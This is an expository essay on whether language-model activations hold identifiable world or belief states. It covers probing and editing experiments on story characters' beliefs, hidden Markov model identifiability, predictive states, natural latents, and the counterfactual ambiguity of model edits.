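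Experiments with stories offer some evidence of a default point of view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model read each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true in the story, although the prompt didn't ask for this. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed the statement, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

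Later work summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* found the same imbalance. When researchers reworded the prompt, the representation of the all-knowing view stayed fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs changed even when the rewording should have made no difference. These belief representations were more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

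This supports a default view of what holds in the story, which is different from a belief about the actual world. Zhu and colleagues interpret the all-knowing view as the model's own belief, but Andreas could reply that it is the belief of the narrator, who is also an agent in the context. The two explanations make the same predictions for these stories because the narrator is always right, but a story told by a liar could distinguish them.

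*Mechanist* (2026) comes closer to a belief about the actual world because it uses facts that models learn in training, such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place. It compares plain questions about a fact with questions asked after the prompt attributes a conflicting belief to someone. A model can answer the plain question correctly and still fail when the other belief is present. The paper identifies attention heads involved in handling such beliefs in two sizes of Pythia and reproduces the finding in another model, OLMo. Models therefore have a default answer when no speaker is specified, but it could still be the answer a typical author would give, so the dispute remains open. Researchers running an intervention test need only state in advance whether the edit concerns the default answer or a particular person's belief.

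### Editing what a character believes

Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations. They selected the attention heads with the best probes and pushed the output $a$ of each one along a direction $\theta$ taken from its probe:

$$a' = a + \alpha\sigma\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the activations along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They then asked what the character believes, with two answers to choose from. In a true-belief story the character sees the change, as when Noor sees the swap, and in a false-belief story the character misses it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column counts only scenarios in which the model got both versions right.

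| Model and edit | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "it is true in the story" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "believed but not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Towards "believed but not true" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

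Pushes in random directions had almost no effect, so the direction matters. Directions found with this task also improved false-belief answers on two other tasks, one of which asked for the character's next action.

The results are weaker as an intervention test, because the researchers scored the edited model against the original stories. If the last edit encoded a belief that is false in the story, the model should also give the false answer when Noor sees the swap, but the researchers would score that answer as a mistake. Some of the loss on true-belief stories may therefore come from the edit working as intended, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of it to answers in an invalid format. DeepSeek improved on one kind of story but got worse on the other, and the share of scenarios with both answers right hardly changed. The experiment shows that these directions influence answers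 about beliefs, but the researchers didn't specify a new belief for Noor and check the output against it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, specified the correct output in advance. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. To make an edit, the researchers ran the model on a second story and copied some activations from that run into the run on the first story. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. The main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

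Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model first finds the answer's position in the story and then retrieves the word. To test this, they asked about Carla's cup, where the answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, the characters and containers appeared in the opposite order with new drinks, and the answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying the final position's activations from a late layer of that run into the original run should transfer the word and produce "tea". Copying them from an earlier layer should transfer only the answer's position, "first drink", and the model should then look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

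Both predictions held. Activations copied from beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, and activations copied from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". The second result is strong evidence because "beer" isn't the correct answer to either question, so the edit can't have worked by copying an answer.

The researchers also edited who could see whom. If the story says that Bob can't observe Carla, the correct answer about Bob's view of her cup is "unknown". When they copied in activations from a version where he could observe her, the answer changed to the drink in the cup. Copying only the activations at the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23, while also copying those at the question and answer worked from layer 10 onwards. Because the edit changed Bob's access to an event, they could work out what he should believe as a result.

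*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on this result. It proposes that a model uses the same small part of its activations for the value a character believes and the real value, and that a separate mechanism at the question selects between them. If so, writing "almond milk" into the shared part doesn't determine whether almond milk is the character's belief or the reality. The researcher would also have to control the selection.

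### Stories with beliefs built in

Prakash and colleagues could predict the correct answers because their prompt contained rules for belief. A character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, and has no belief about a container they can't observe. If the character has no belief, the model must answer "unknown". These rules map the story to each character's beliefs and determine the correct answer after an edit. In ordinary prose, characters can also form beliefs by inference. Bob might guess that Carla's cup contains coffee because a customer has just ordered coffee.

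They had first tried a less restricted set of stories, BigToM, the source of the story about Noor. In one of its stories, somebody opens a gate, which releases water and leads to a flood. If a researcher changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the flood no longer makes sense. The researchers therefore wrote simple templates in which they could change a character, an object or a drink and leave everything else intact. They also used only stories that the model already answered correctly, and chose models with more than 80 percent accuracy on the task. (They report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM.)

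More complicated stories can meet the same requirements if a program writes them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) generates stories in which people enter and leave rooms, move objects, and tell each other things in private or aloud. Some secretly witness an event, and others are distracted and miss it. The program tracks what each person believes about every object and what each person thinks the others believe, then derives the questions and answers from these records. The stories are longer but still form a closed domain.

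No such record exists for Anna and Ben. If characters believed whatever they heard, Ben would believe that the bank was closed. But in the next sentence he goes anyway, perhaps because he didn't believe Anna or only wanted the cash machine outside.

Two papers intervene on models working with freer text, but neither edits a character's belief about a particular fact, so neither extends the method of Prakash and colleagues to open-ended prose. *Stories in Space* (2026) has a model read freeform stories and rate a concept such as happiness after each sentence. Steering the activations towards happiness changes how these ratings develop over the story. Because the ratings come from the model itself, they show that the edit had an effect but provide no independent standard for how happy the story should now seem. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identifies components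 associated with features of agency, events and setting, then intervenes on them while the model writes a story.

### What a chosen viewpoint leaves open

Assigning each state to a viewpoint removes some contradictions. The bank can be closed according to Anna and open in the story, and a researcher can edit either state. But this doesn't resolve every contradiction. Watson narrates both accounts of his war wound, so they conflict within a single viewpoint.

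A chosen viewpoint can also be as incomplete as the story. The passage gives no more information about what Anna believes than about the bank's doors, so her belief is underdetermined too. Ben may have no opinion about some facts, so his view needs a third value besides true and false. Prakash and colleagues use the answer "unknown" for this.

The continuation rule must also specify whose view the output should follow. If a researcher changes Anna's belief and the next sentence is about Ben at the counter, the output may provide no evidence about the edit. A direct question such as "What does Anna believe?" avoids this problem. The experiments on characters' beliefs use such questions, so they test the model's answers about a text, which may not follow the same view as its continuation of that text.

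The number of viewpoints is another problem, because people have beliefs about each other's beliefs. With $n$ characters, the number of viewpoints at depth $k$, where nobody has a view about his or her own view, is

$$n(n-1)^{k-1}.$$

Five characters have 5 views of the facts, 20 views of each other's views, and 80 views at the third level. The story-writing program stops at the second level, but a novelist can go further. For example, a plot about a swindle may depend on Ben knowing that Anna thinks he believed her, which is a third-level view.

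In some texts, we can't count the viewpoints even at the first level. "People in town said the bank was closed" doesn't identify the people or imply that they all meant the same thing. Each article in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia has one author, whereas a real article may have dozens who rewrite each other's sentences. Andreas acknowledges that training data also includes text written without any particular intention to communicate, and text from automated processes. If a timer posts "Branch closed" on a bank's website every evening, there may be no writer's belief about that evening to edit.

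Viewpoints can also merge within a sentence. Suppose a novel continues, "The bank was closed, of course. It was always closed when he needed money." The narrator may be reporting a fact, or repeating Ben's complaint in Ben's own words. Changing "closed" to "open" makes the bank open in the story on the first reading, but on the second it changes only Ben's opinion, and the bank may still be closed.

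## Could unlimited text reveal what the hidden state is?

More text can answer some of the questions that the passage about Anna and Ben leaves open, though perhaps not all. If the next page mentions a cashier, the bank was a business. Statisticians call hidden states identifiable if a researcher who knew the exact probability of every possible text could work out which states lie behind them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for methods that learn representations. Such a method is identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true hidden factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale.

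Some hidden states cannot be identified from any amount of data. Suppose Dana tosses one fair coin repeatedly and writes down the results, while Eli does the same with two fair coins, tossing them in turn. In both cases, every sequence of $n$ results has probability $(1/2)^n$. A reader therefore cannot tell from a record of any length whether Dana or Eli made it, or which of Eli's coins comes next.

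Now suppose a researcher trains a network on Eli's records and tries to edit the activations from "coin A is next" to "coin B is next". The edit has a clear target, because anyone watching Eli could say which coin is next. But heads has a probability of one half with either coin, so the output can't show whether the network followed the edit. (Brodjian and colleagues left out Othello edits for this reason.)

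Fay's case is worse. She has one coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and another that lands heads 10 percent of the time, and she picks one at random before every toss. Heads still comes up half the time, and earlier results give no information about later ones, so her records look exactly like Dana's and Eli's. But if a researcher edits Fay's state to the coin that favours heads, the correct probability of heads becomes 0.9, while in Eli's case it stays at 0.5 after any edit. The records alone can't show which answer is right, so someone has to know how they were produced.

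### Many hidden models for the same text

The standard description of such set-ups is a hidden Markov model, which consists of hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them and producing symbols on the way. Write $T^{(x)}$ for a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, produces the symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. Let $\pi$ be the row of starting probabilities and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The probability of a sequence is then

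$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \pi\, T^{(x_1)} T^{(x_2)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, \mathbf{1}.$$

Other hidden models can always give the same probabilities. The easiest way to make one is to copy a state and divide the probability of entering it between the original and the copy. Eli's second coin is such a copy. Every hidden Markov model allows this, so text alone can never establish how many hidden states there are.

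Different models with the same number of states can also give every text the same probability. If $S$ is an invertible matrix whose rows each add up to 1, then replacing $\pi$ with $\pi S$ and every $T^{(x)}$ with $S^{-1} T^{(x)} S$ changes no probability. In the product above, each $S$ except the last cancels against the $S^{-1}$ that follows it, and the last $S$ leaves the column of ones unchanged because its rows add up to 1. The new tables describe a hidden Markov model as long as none of their entries is negative. If all the original entries are above zero, this holds for any $S$ close enough to the identity matrix. The model then usually belongs to a continuous family of models that produce the same text from different states.

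Extra assumptions can remove this freedom. If each symbol depends only on the current state and the number of states is known, the probabilities determine almost every such model, apart from the names of its states. But text cannot confirm that the assumed number of states is correct.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, argue that ordinary language has the same problem. They describe text as a lossy record of hidden states, in which different states can lead to similar wording. They conclude that text alone underdetermines how the world behind it works, so more data may not help. They don't prove this, and the reason they give isn't enough by itself. Suppose Fay kept each of her biased coins for a thousand tosses before choosing again. A single toss would still be compatible with either coin, but a long record would show that there are two kinds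 of stretch and how often each produces heads. Ambiguity in individual observations therefore doesn't rule out learning the hidden model from many of them. But even someone who has learned the model perfectly may not know the state at a particular moment.

### States defined by what can follow

A different approach groups histories by what can follow them, without assuming hidden states. For sequences that follow strict rules, two histories belong to the same class if the same continuations are allowed after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that if there are finitely many classes, a machine with finitely many states can recognise the allowed sequences, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state per class. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one allowed continuation.

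*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this theorem into a test for networks. It also showed why checking only the next move, as most earlier tests did, is not enough. Its example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Two boards may allow the same moves for a long time before a column fills on one of them, so only longer continuations can distinguish them.

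The test has two parts, compression and distinction. Compression checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same state. The score is the share of pairs with no detected difference. Distinction uses openings that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

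They applied the test to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and some from random walks. They also tested the two Othello networks of Li, Hopkins and colleagues.

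| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their top predictions were legal turns, and probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91 percent of cases. But the network trained on shortest routes mostly failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, and it performed badly with detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, the share fell to 8 percent, while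 the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes every time.

Large language models gave a similar result on logic puzzles. The prompts described where three people might sit, and the state was the set of seating plans that the statements still allowed. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 0.53. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show that a model can solve the puzzles without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

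The researchers needed a cutoff to apply the test, because a network gives every continuation some probability. They counted a continuation as allowed if each step had a probability above 0.01. With a cutoff of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. The street map determines which continuations are really allowed, so the researchers could at least see what each cutoff got wrong.

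Myhill–Nerode classes ignore how probable an allowed continuation is. A field called computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and other physicists developed, groups histories by the probabilities instead. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are in the same class if

$$P(F \mid h) = P(F \mid h') \quad \text{for every possible future } F.$$

Researchers in the field call these classes causal states, although the definition is predictive and involves no interventions. Two contexts belong to the same class if everything that can follow has the same probability after either one.

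Predictive states are unique because they are defined only by the probabilities of observable events. Dana, Eli and Fay have different hidden states, but anyone who applies the definition to their records finds a single predictive state, since every history gives the same probabilities for the next tosses. Any other summary of the past that predicts the future equally well must distinguish at least as many histories.

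Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, use this idea for systems that respond to actions. They describe a state as a list of predictions of the form "if I do this, I will observe that". They show that a system whose smallest hidden-state model has $k$ states needs at most $k$ such predictions, from which one can calculate all the others as weighted sums. The reason is easiest to see without actions. After a history $h$, the probability of a future $F$ is

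$$P(F \mid h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{state } i \mid h)\, P(F \mid \text{state } i).$$

Each future therefore corresponds to a list of $k$ numbers, its probability from each hidden state, and at most $k$ such lists can be linearly independent. Two researchers might choose different sets of predictions, but both sets would separate the same histories. There may be infinitely many predictive states even when $k = 2$, because different histories can give different odds for the two hidden states.

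This removes the problem that Eli's coins posed for intervention tests. Two different predictive states always give different probabilities to some continuation, so an edit from one to the other can always show in the output, though perhaps only many steps later. The probabilities also supply the continuation rule.

### Predictive states in ordinary prose

Suppose two novels are alike except that one has the sentence "Anna told Ben that the bank was closed" and the other has "Anna informed Ben that the bank was shut". The world state is the same in both. The predictive states differ, because a writer who prefers "informed" to "told" is more likely to write "purchased" instead of "bought" on the next page. Spelling has the same effect, since a text with "colour" in its first paragraph will probably have "neighbour" rather than "neighbor" in its tenth.

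Later sentences can also quote any part of the earlier text. Ben may come back and complain, "You said closed, not shut!" That complaint fits one of the novels much better than the other. For almost any two contexts, some continuation will be more likely after one than after the other, so almost every context may be its own predictive state.

Such a state is well defined, but it amounts to little more than the text itself. A researcher can still use it as an edit target by choosing a second text and trying to make the network continue as if it had read that one. Prakash and colleagues did something similar when they copied activations from one story into another, but their stories followed templates, so they could say which fact each copy should transfer. With two passages of ordinary prose, success would show that the network behaves as if it had read the other passage, but it would not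 separate the effect of a closed bank from that of a formal style.

Predictive states can be too coarse as well as too fine. If Ben's shoe size doesn't affect the probability of any continuation, worlds where he wears size 42 and size 44 belong to the same predictive state. No text about him could reveal which size he wears, just as nothing in Eli's records reveals the next coin.

To ignore the effects of style, a researcher could choose a set of questions, such as "Is the bank open?" and "Where is Ben?", and count contexts as the same state if they give the same probabilities to the answers. This grouping comes closer to a world state, but it is no longer unique because it depends on which questions the researcher chooses.

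The probabilities of what follows a text depend on the collection it comes from as well as on its words. "The bank was closed" has different likely continuations in newspaper reports and in crime novels, so the predictive states also depend on the collection. Long contexts tend to occur only once, so nobody can count what usually follows them. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate the probabilities with a language model, and if that model is the one being tested, it would be checked against its own predictions.

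### A theorem about concepts behind words

More hopeful results start from an assumption about how text comes about. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that a hidden combination of concepts $c$ generates both a context $x$ and the next word $y$. The concepts might include topic, sentiment and tense, each with a limited number of values. In their model,

$$p(x, y) = \sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

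The network turns the context into a list of final-layer activations $f(x)$, from which it computes the probability of each word. Under the paper's conditions, these activations satisfy

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b.$$

The bracket contains the log probability of each possible combination of concepts $c_i$ given the context. The matrix $A$ and the constant $b$ are the same for all contexts. If this is right, a network trained only to predict words ends up with activations that are weighted sums of these log probabilities, plus a constant. That would help explain why simple probes and added vectors often work. It would also mean that an added vector changes the odds on a concept rather than setting it to a definite value.

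The derivation uses the relative probabilities of words. For two words $y_j$ and $y_0$, the logarithm of $p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_0 \mid x)$ equals the difference between their final-layer weights in the network, multiplied by $f(x)$. The assumed model also expresses this logarithm in terms of the concepts. With enough words, one can set the two expressions equal and solve for $f(x)$. This leaves a correction term, which Liu and colleagues need to show is small.

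Its size depends on how ambiguous the text is. They write $c^*$ for the most probable combination of concepts given both the context and the next word, and define the ambiguity as

$$\epsilon = 1 - p(c = c^* \mid x, y).$$

If $\epsilon = 0$, the text reveals every concept, and the paper drops the correction entirely. (This case needs some care, because the formula then contains logarithms of zero.) For small $\epsilon$, each part of the correction has a size of roughly at most

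$$2\,\mathrm{TV}\,|\log \epsilon| + \delta.$$

$\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much two words differ, without context, in what they indicate about the concepts. $\delta$ limits how much they can differ in this way once the context is known. Less ambiguity doesn't necessarily make the bound smaller, because $|\log \epsilon|$ grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, $|\log \epsilon|$ is about 13.8, and a $\mathrm{TV}$ of 0.1 still allows an error of about 2.8.

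The full set of conditions is as follows:

- The concepts account for every connection between the context and the next word.
- The network has learned the true probabilities of words.
- There are enough words whose final-layer weights differ in independent ways, one more than the number of activations.
- For these words, $\mathrm{TV}$ shrinks faster than $1/|\log \epsilon|$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.
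- For the same words, $\delta$ also approaches zero.

The first condition is hard to meet for ordinary text. The "concepts" must include style, because style affects the next word, and they must include the exact wording of anything the text might quote, because the next word may be part of a quotation. In the extreme case, $c$ could be the context itself. A process that first picks an entire context, writes it down, and then picks the next word fits the assumed model perfectly, and $\epsilon$ is zero because the text reveals which context was picked. So concepts can fit the model with a small $\epsilon$ without being ones that people would recognise. The theorem connects activations to whichever set of concepts one has assumed, and several sets may qualify.

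A small $\epsilon$ is also implausible if the concepts are supposed to describe a complete world. If the 192 states that fit the passage about Anna and Ben were equally probable, the best guess would be right once in 192 times, so $\epsilon$ would be about 0.995. One more word would rarely change $\epsilon$ much. A researcher could reduce $\epsilon$ by leaving out the hour and everything else the text doesn't settle, but then $c$ would no longer be the full state.

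The condition on $\delta$ is another difficulty. Suppose the context leaves the two readings of "bank" equally likely. "Cash" is 50 times as likely as "fish" to come next if the bank is a business, and one-fiftieth as likely if it is a riverbank. Seeing "cash" instead of "fish" then changes the logarithm of each reading's probability by about 3.9, which is far from zero. The two words therefore can't both belong to the set the theorem uses, and neither can any other pair that clearly separates the readings. For a version of Llama-2 with 4,096 final-layer activations, the set must contain 4,097 words.

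If the condition holds for all concepts, as its formula requires, changing the context can hardly affect the relative probabilities of these words. The proof calculates the activations from those relative probabilities, so the activations would have to be nearly the same for every context unless the weights for the words were almost linearly dependent. A network that handles ordinary prose seems unlikely to satisfy the condition in a useful way. Liu and colleagues call the conditions mild but acknowledge that the one on $\mathrm{TV}$ is difficult to verify in practice.

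Their experiments support the theorem's consequences more than its assumptions. In simulations with known hidden variables, a linear classifier recovered those variables better when more variables were observed, which left less ambiguity. For real models, nobody knows the true hidden variables, so the researchers used word pairs for 27 concepts, such as "actor" and "actress" or "accept" and "accepted". In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, the direction between the two sides of a pair lined up with the classifier for the same concept and much less with the classifiers for other concepts. This is good evidence that some concepts have their own directions. But the researchers chose pairs in which each concept has an obvious value, unlike the hour at which a man set out for the bank.

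Other theorems show that hidden concepts can be identified using information that plain text lacks. Joshi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". They assume that activations are linear in the concepts and that no two concepts always change together. Their method then recovers the concepts that vary within pairs, up to order and scale. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare classes of observations, such as images labelled "shark" and "turtle", and show that enough diversity between the classes identifies the concepts that distinguish them. Their result doesn't require linearity, but it does require the hidden concepts to generate the observations through a smooth, invertible function, and the function can't be inverted for a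 passage that fits 192 states.

### Natural latents

Two people may use different hidden variables to explain the same data. In related work, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study the foundations of AI alignment, ask when those variables must nevertheless agree. They answer with two conditions, and call a hidden variable that meets both a natural latent.

Split the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the simplest exact version, a hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it satisfies

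$$\text{mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

$$\text{redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, one part gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

Suppose Fay picks one of her biased coins at the start and keeps it for 200 tosses. Let $X_1$ be the first hundred results and $X_2$ the last hundred. Given the coin, the two halves are independent, so the choice of coin satisfies mediation. Each half will contain about 90 heads or about 10, so either one is enough to identify the coin almost without error, and redundancy very nearly holds. If Fay instead picks a new coin before each toss, redundancy fails because neither half gives any information about the coins she picked in the other.

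Suppose Anna uses a natural latent $\Lambda$ and Ben uses another hidden variable $M$ that also satisfies mediation and predicts the same data. For any fixed value of $M$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But by redundancy, both always equal $\Lambda$. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so each value of $M$ allows just one value of $\Lambda$, which means $M$ determines $\Lambda$. If $M$ is also a natural latent, $\Lambda$ determines $M$ as well, and the two differ only in the names of their values. Wentworth and Lorell extend the result to cases where the conditions hold approximately, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

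An intervention test would need this from a hidden state, because researchers with different models could then agree on what to edit. But many kinds of data have no natural latent. For example, two witnesses might each answer yes or no and agree nine times out of ten. Each sometimes says yes when the other says no, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either answer alone, and a constant can't explain why the witnesses usually agree. A hidden variable such as what really happened may well explain the agreement, but the conditions don't force everyone to choose the same variable.

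A novel has a similar problem. Let $X_1$ be its first half and $X_2$ its second. Each half shows that the novel is in English, but including only the language in $\Lambda$ doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share characters, places and events. $\Lambda$ must include more details to explain these connections, and each detail has to be recoverable from either half alone. Suppose Ben borrows an umbrella in chapter 2. This makes it more likely that he returns one in chapter 30, so it connects the two halves. If he never returns it, the second half may contain no evidence that he borrowed it, and redundancy fails.

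Details that a text keeps repeating, such as the town where a story takes place, come closest to meeting both conditions. British spelling repeats just as reliably, so it would also belong to $\Lambda$, even though it isn't part of the story's world. A fact that comes up once, such as whether the bank was closed that day, is much less likely to qualify.

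## After an edit, what else should change?

Suppose everyone agrees on the original state behind the passage about Anna and Ben: the bank was closed, Anna knew it, and she told Ben the truth. A researcher then edits the activations to represent the bank as open. The text still has Anna telling Ben that it was closed, so something else must change. She may have lied, she may have been mistaken, or she may have been right if the bank opened after she spoke. The edit specifies only that the bank was open, so the researcher has to work out the rest of the new state.

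The obvious rule is to keep every other fact that is compatible with the edit, but it fails when two such facts can't both be true after the edit. This doesn't happen in Othello, where one disc can change colour while the other 63 squares stay as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* give the example of an unlit match in a dark room. "The room is dark" is compatible with supposing that I struck the match, and so is "The room is dark only if I did not strike the match", but together they imply that I didn't strike it. Similarly, if an edit makes the bank open, we can keep "Anna said that the bank was closed" or "Anna never says anything false", but not both, and the rule doesn't determine which to give up.

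### Two compatriots

Model editing, which usually changes a model's weights rather than its activations, raises the same question. Hase and colleagues list it among their open problems as the "problem of many possible worlds". Their example is learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. A typical test would check the probability the model gives "American" after "Obama's nationality is", but the edit doesn't settle what that probability should be.

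An illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the answer is. Ignore third countries, and assume that neither man's nationality carries information about the other's. Let $a$ be the probability before the edit that Obama is Canadian, and $b$ the probability that Trudeau is American. After the edit,

$$P(\text{Obama is American} \mid \text{compatriots}) = \frac{(1-a)\,b}{(1-a)\,b + a\,(1-b)}.$$

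If $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.004$, this is $0.003996 / 0.004992$, or about 0.80. Swapping the two priors gives about 0.20. Before the edit, either set of priors makes it almost certain that Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian, so two people who each held one set would agree on every ordinary question. After the edit, they would disagree about the most likely answer. A survey of annotators could hardly settle who is right, since few people can tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.004.

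Hase and colleagues treat this dependence on earlier beliefs as a separate difficulty, the problem of background beliefs, and explain it with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen, finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people with different beliefs about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

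Two language models could also respond differently to the same edit without either being wrong. A researcher could measure a model's beliefs with prompts or probes, then work out the correct change for that model. Hase and colleagues recommend checking these beliefs, and in 2024 they knew of no work on model editing that had considered them. In the compatriots example, however, errors of 0.003 in both priors could reverse the answer, so the measurements would have to be extremely precise.

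Edits often leave this much open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, many other addresses would be possible, and most edits that only deny a fact have the same problem. With stranger edits, even listing the possibilities is hard. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese home and told the public it was rock.

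An edit also usually lacks the context that a listener would use to interpret it. The Space Needle edit may consist of only a prompt and the new answer "London". A listener could tell whether the speaker meant that somebody had moved the tower from Seattle or that it had always been in London, and these lead to different answers about Seattle's history. The listener would also know how far to trust the speaker. Hase and colleagues note that developers may want a model to accept corrections from them but resist false claims from users. The datasets don't specify which of these situations an edit represents, so it is unclear whether the model should accept the edit at all.

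### Which world is closest?

David Lewis's theory of fiction compares worlds by how close they are to the actual one. He used the same comparison for counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been true if things had been different. On his account, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

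In a 1979 article, Lewis ranked the criteria for how close a possible world is to the actual one. The most important is avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, followed by matching actual history exactly over as large a region as possible, and then avoiding even small breaches. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. In the closest worlds, history therefore tends to match actual history exactly until shortly before the supposed event, when a small breach brings the event about.

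This gives a partial answer if we treat the original story about Anna as the actual world. Suppose we edit the story so that the bank was open when she spoke. In the closest worlds, she is still honest and has seen almost all the same things, so perhaps a clerk unlocked the doors just after she walked past, and she was mistaken rather than lying. But if we specify only that the bank was open when Ben arrived, it could have opened after she spoke, in which case she was right. The answer depends on a time that the edit did not specify.

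Specifying the time doesn't help with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In a passage Rieger quotes, Quine wonders whether any coherent theory of counterfactuals is possible. His example concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. One could say, "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian," but one could equally say that Verdi would have been French. On Lewis's account, neither statement is true if the closest worlds where both are Italian are exactly as close as the closest worlds where both are French. If worlds where they share some other nationality are further away, it is true only that they would have been either both Italian or both French.

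Quine's conclusion is too sweeping, since Lewis's account handles many other counterfactuals well. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity accounts mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and were not originally trying to say when particular ones are true. This helps explain why such accounts often fail to supply the answer to a test question. They also rank worlds without giving them probabilities, whereas a language model outputs probabilities.

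Learning a fact can also require different changes from supposing it. Someone who learns that the bank was open still knows that Anna said it was closed, and has to explain why she said it. If they instead suppose that the bank had been open, they may conclude that Anna, who is honest, would have told Ben so. The passage would then have been worded differently, but an edit to the activations leaves its words in place. The researcher has to decide in advance whether the edit is meant to represent learning or supposing.

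### Facts that summarise other facts

Sometimes an edit has no single correct effect, even when the researcher knows all the relevant causes. Spirtes and Scheines showed this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004) with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which helps cause it. In the example, each is either high or low.

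| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium could leave their risk of heart disease at 10 percent or 80 percent, depending on how the treatment affects HDL and LDL. We can't determine which from medical records. In the example, HDL is high in 20 percent of people and LDL in 40 percent, independently of each other. About 61 percent of people with a medium total therefore have heart disease, which matches neither of the two possible risks after treatment.

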